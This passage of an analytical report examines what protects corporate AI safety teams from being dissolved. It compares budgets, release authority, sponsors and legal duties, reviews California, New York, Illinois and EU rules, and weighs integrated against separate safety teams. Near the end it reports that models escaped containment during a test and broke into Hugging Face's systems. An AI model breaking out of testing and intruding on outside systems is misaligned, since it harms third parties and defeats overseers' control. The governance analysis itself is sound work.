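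### Six possible protections

The interviews and the earlier closures suggest six things that might protect a team. For each, the table compares a team or body that had it with one that didn't, and gives a case that complicates the comparison.

| Possible protection | Had it | Lacked it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed for every release | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for its required reviews: survived | Superalignment: dissolved | OpenAI split up Preparedness, which tested its leading models |
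| Control of its own budget | No known company team; METR, outside the companies, has its own funds | Superalignment: dissolved | METR still needs a company's permission to work inside it |
| Release authority | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: survived | Microsoft's Ethics and Society: closed | Google DeepMind's alignment team grew without a known veto |
| Senior sponsor | Google DeepMind's alignment team: grew | Superalignment after November 2023: dissolved | Superalignment had a powerful sponsor until then |
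| Reporting line outside product and research | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI: survived | Microsoft's Ethics and Society: closed | Google split Responsible Innovation after moving it to global affairs |
| Legal duties | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: survived | AGI Readiness: dissolved | Meta split its Responsible AI team after it took on compliance work |

When every release requires a team's work, that requirement seems to protect the work better than the team. OpenAI could divide Preparedness because other people could run the tests, but it could not easily stop testing. Superalignment's research had no release deadline, and some of it may have ended. Google's Responsible Innovation team was between these two cases, because most projects could skip its reviews and Google could weaken the team without delaying its products.

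The value of an independent budget is hard to judge because no company team is known to have had one. Superalignment's promised share of computing power came closest, but executives still decided which chips the team received. An independent budget might have let the team continue its experiments for a while after losing executives' support, but it would not have stopped executives from reassigning the staff.

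Authority over releases appears to have been less valuable in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board committee has survived and says it has used its power to delay releases, but it is a group of directors with no research staff to lose. When the arrangement was new, one observer told O'Brien (2025) that the commitments might be "words on paper and pretty divorced from anything that actually happens". Microsoft had already bypassed one such safeguard in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the joint safety board's approval. A veto helps only if people know they must ask for permission and expect consequences if they don't.

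The most common protection is a senior sponsor, which is also the easiest to lose. Shane Legg's support for DeepMind's alignment researchers lasted, while Ilya Sutskever's for Superalignment ended after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. A sponsor gives a team influence that its formal position does not, so the team loses that influence when the sponsor leaves. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that particular leaders' support had brought them money, staff and help in negotiations, but they did not describe a way to keep those things under a new leader.

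Microsoft provides the clearest comparison of reporting lines. Its Office of Responsible AI, which reported to the company's president, survived the same winter that the engineering organisation closed its own Ethics and Society team. But the office also wrote company rules and reviewed risky projects, so its reporting line may not explain why it survived. At Google, Responsible Innovation did not survive even though it reported outside product and research. Moving a team away from the engineers can also stop it from hearing about their plans.

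In 2019, Metcalf and colleagues found ethics owners weighing whether to report to an executive who dealt with the company's internal technology or one who dealt more with the outside world. The first controls the systems that need to change, but the second is more likely to care about regulators and the company's reputation.

In theory, legal duties should protect a team best, because they remain in force when news coverage ends, but the evidence from teams is mixed. OpenAI cannot abolish its board committee without dealing with California's attorney general. Yet it split up its Preparedness team seven months after a California law began requiring it to publish and follow a safety framework.

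A dozen teams are too few to separate the effects of these protections. The survivors usually had several at once, and a company that values a team is more likely to give it both a sponsor and a required task. Still, the pattern suggests that a team is safest when it does a specific job that someone outside the team needs and that would go undone if the team closed.

### What the new laws require

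Three American state laws and a European code now place duties on developers of the most capable models. None of them clearly requires a company to keep a separate safety team, and they differ in how much they cover internal organisation.

| Rule | Main duties | What it asks of the company's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Internal governance to carry out the framework, and a channel for anonymous concerns |
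| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Somebody must do this work, but the company can choose who |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Staff who can supply the auditor with evidence, but apparently no particular team |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; give the framework to the EU's AI Office | Named responsibilities at several levels, with enough staff, money and computing power |

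SB 53 requires the company to describe how it tests for catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and reviews both before a release. The company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If the framework names an officer or a committee, the company can't quietly stop using them. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law protects an internal arrangement mainly by making its removal visible.

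SB 53 also addresses the personal risk that Ali and colleagues described. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. That protection might have helped the man who left his company rather than become a whistleblower. The law does not clearly cover a researcher who takes information to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is close to what OpenAI's dismissed researchers were arguing about.

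The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The difference matters because a named senior person gives regulators someone to question, whereas a duty to publish a document can be spread across a company.

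Illinois adds an annual outside audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in a state law for large frontier developers. The audit could protect internal safety staff indirectly, because an auditor needs records, test results and people who can explain them. It could also encourage a company to employ people who are good at satisfying auditors, which is a different skill from finding new dangers.

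The European code covers company organisation in the most detail. It is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring that work and checking it independently. The code offers a standard way to comply, in which the heads of research or product manage the risks they create and another executive monitors that work. That executive must not also run research or product development.

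OpenAI signed the code, and in July 2026 it put research and safety under a single vice-president, Mia Glaese. This may comply with the code, because under the standard arrangement Glaese could be responsible for managing the risks as long as another executive monitored them. It would be harder to justify under the code if nobody outside research and product development monitored the risks. Signatories are also supposed to provide computing power to the people responsible for risk.

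### Evidence from corporate diversity programmes

The laws mostly require companies to make someone responsible but let them decide whether that person has a team. The effects of this approach in AI safety are not yet known, but there is better evidence about corporate diversity, where employers faced a similar choice for decades.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers had to tell the government each year how many men and women of each race they employed in each kind of job. The researchers combined those figures with a survey of when each workplace had adopted various diversity measures to see whether its managers became more diverse afterwards.

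The broadest gains in diversity among managers followed measures that made someone responsible, such as an affirmative action plan, a committee or full-time diversity staff. Appointing full-time staff raised the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man by 11 to 14 percent, and committees did at least as well for most of these groups. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Training managers to recognise bias and rating them on diversity had the least effect. Training and mentoring worked better where someone was responsible for results.

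This supports giving safety work to named people, and suggests that principles and training without them will achieve little. It is weaker support for a separate team, because a committee of managers from across a company could do as well as specialists. The study also can't rule out that employers appointed diversity staff after becoming more serious about diversity. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between workplaces, but a change in an employer's commitment is harder to measure.

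The bigger difficulty is that AI safety has no equivalent of the yearly count used to measure a diversity officer's results. If a model causes no disaster, the safety staff may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous. A company can therefore make someone responsible for safety and still have no way to tell whether that person is succeeding.

Research on discrimination law shows how this could go wrong. Ahlawat and colleagues drew on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that vague laws let employers define compliance for themselves. Employers created offices and procedures that sometimes did little to reduce discrimination. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar process in privacy law, where regulators and judges gradually came to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that a company was obeying the law.

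This is consistent with Kalev and colleagues' findings, because an office can improve matters on average and still be an empty formality at some companies. Frontier AI laws are especially open to the problem because they rely on frameworks that the companies write, and a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found vague phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often could not tell who had the final say.

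### Separate teams or integrated ones

When OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, it argued for integration on the grounds that safety has to enter development earlier. The interview studies support its point about timing. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their advice worked best while a product was still being designed, when it could change the project's direction. More often, product teams came to them after training a model and just before launch, when any serious recommendation meant a delay.

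Safety staff who are integrated into engineering groups also hear about plans sooner. A member of one central ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, and had to "go out and find the products to work with". In some companies, product managers kept even their launch dates secret from colleagues who might need time to fix a problem.

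The case for keeping safety staff separate from product teams rests on what happens when the two disagree. In one dispute that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, an ethics team wanted to block some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team, which made the final decision, considered those uses an exciting selling point and refused, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. A safety specialist working for that product team would have had to raise the same objection with the person who decided their next promotion.

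Some ethics staff don't want the final say. The scientist who complained about teams cutting corners to move faster also thought that product managers should make the decision, because they had to weigh safety against usefulness and cost. That view is reasonable for ordinary products but less persuasive for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the people at risk are neither the company's customers nor its staff.

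A company can have both early involvement and independent authority, though the debate often treats them as alternatives. Microsoft does this with a central office and trained people in its product groups. For the same reason, the European code separates managing a risk from monitoring it. Having both costs more than having either alone, and the central office still needs senior support when a product group disagrees with it.

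#### Robinson's argument from nuclear power

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team and the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to contain its models during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

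Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working and did not blame them. He thought the company was moving too fast for them to take enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

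OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These are the kind of layers Robinson wanted, but they do not address his complaint about the pace of launches.

Nobody can foresee every fault in a new kind of product, which is an argument for trial and error. Some of the ethics staff in the 2023 interviews accepted releasing a product and then reviewing it, partly because they lacked the resources to fix everything first. Nuclear engineers also have decades of experience with similar reactors, while AI developers are still discovering what their models can do. But this argument works only when the first failure is small enough to learn from, so it is weak for a model that can break into other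 companies' systems.

Redundancy requires layers of protection that fail independently. A company could build several layers inside its product groups without a separate safety team, but if the same executive can waive the testing, the monitoring and the delay, a single bad decision can remove all three. This is the best argument for putting at least one layer outside the control of the people who want to launch.

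American nuclear rules require quality assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" and direct access to senior managers, but they do not prescribe one structure for every company. Aviation rules require large American airlines to employ a full-time director of safety. Lawmakers could adopt either approach for AI. A rule like the nuclear one would let a company integrate its safety staff into other teams, provided it protected their ability to object. A rule like the airline one would make it harder for a company to leave its top safety post empty, as OpenAI did with the head of Preparedness role for most of 2025.

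When OpenAI split up Preparedness, The Next Web proposed judging integration by whether OpenAI would announce the next pause itself or somebody else would discover it. Constantin reported that in the same week as Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company with integrated safety work can evidently stop a launch. But OpenAI did so during the heaviest scrutiny in its history, so the decision is weak evidence of what the same structure would do in a quieter year.
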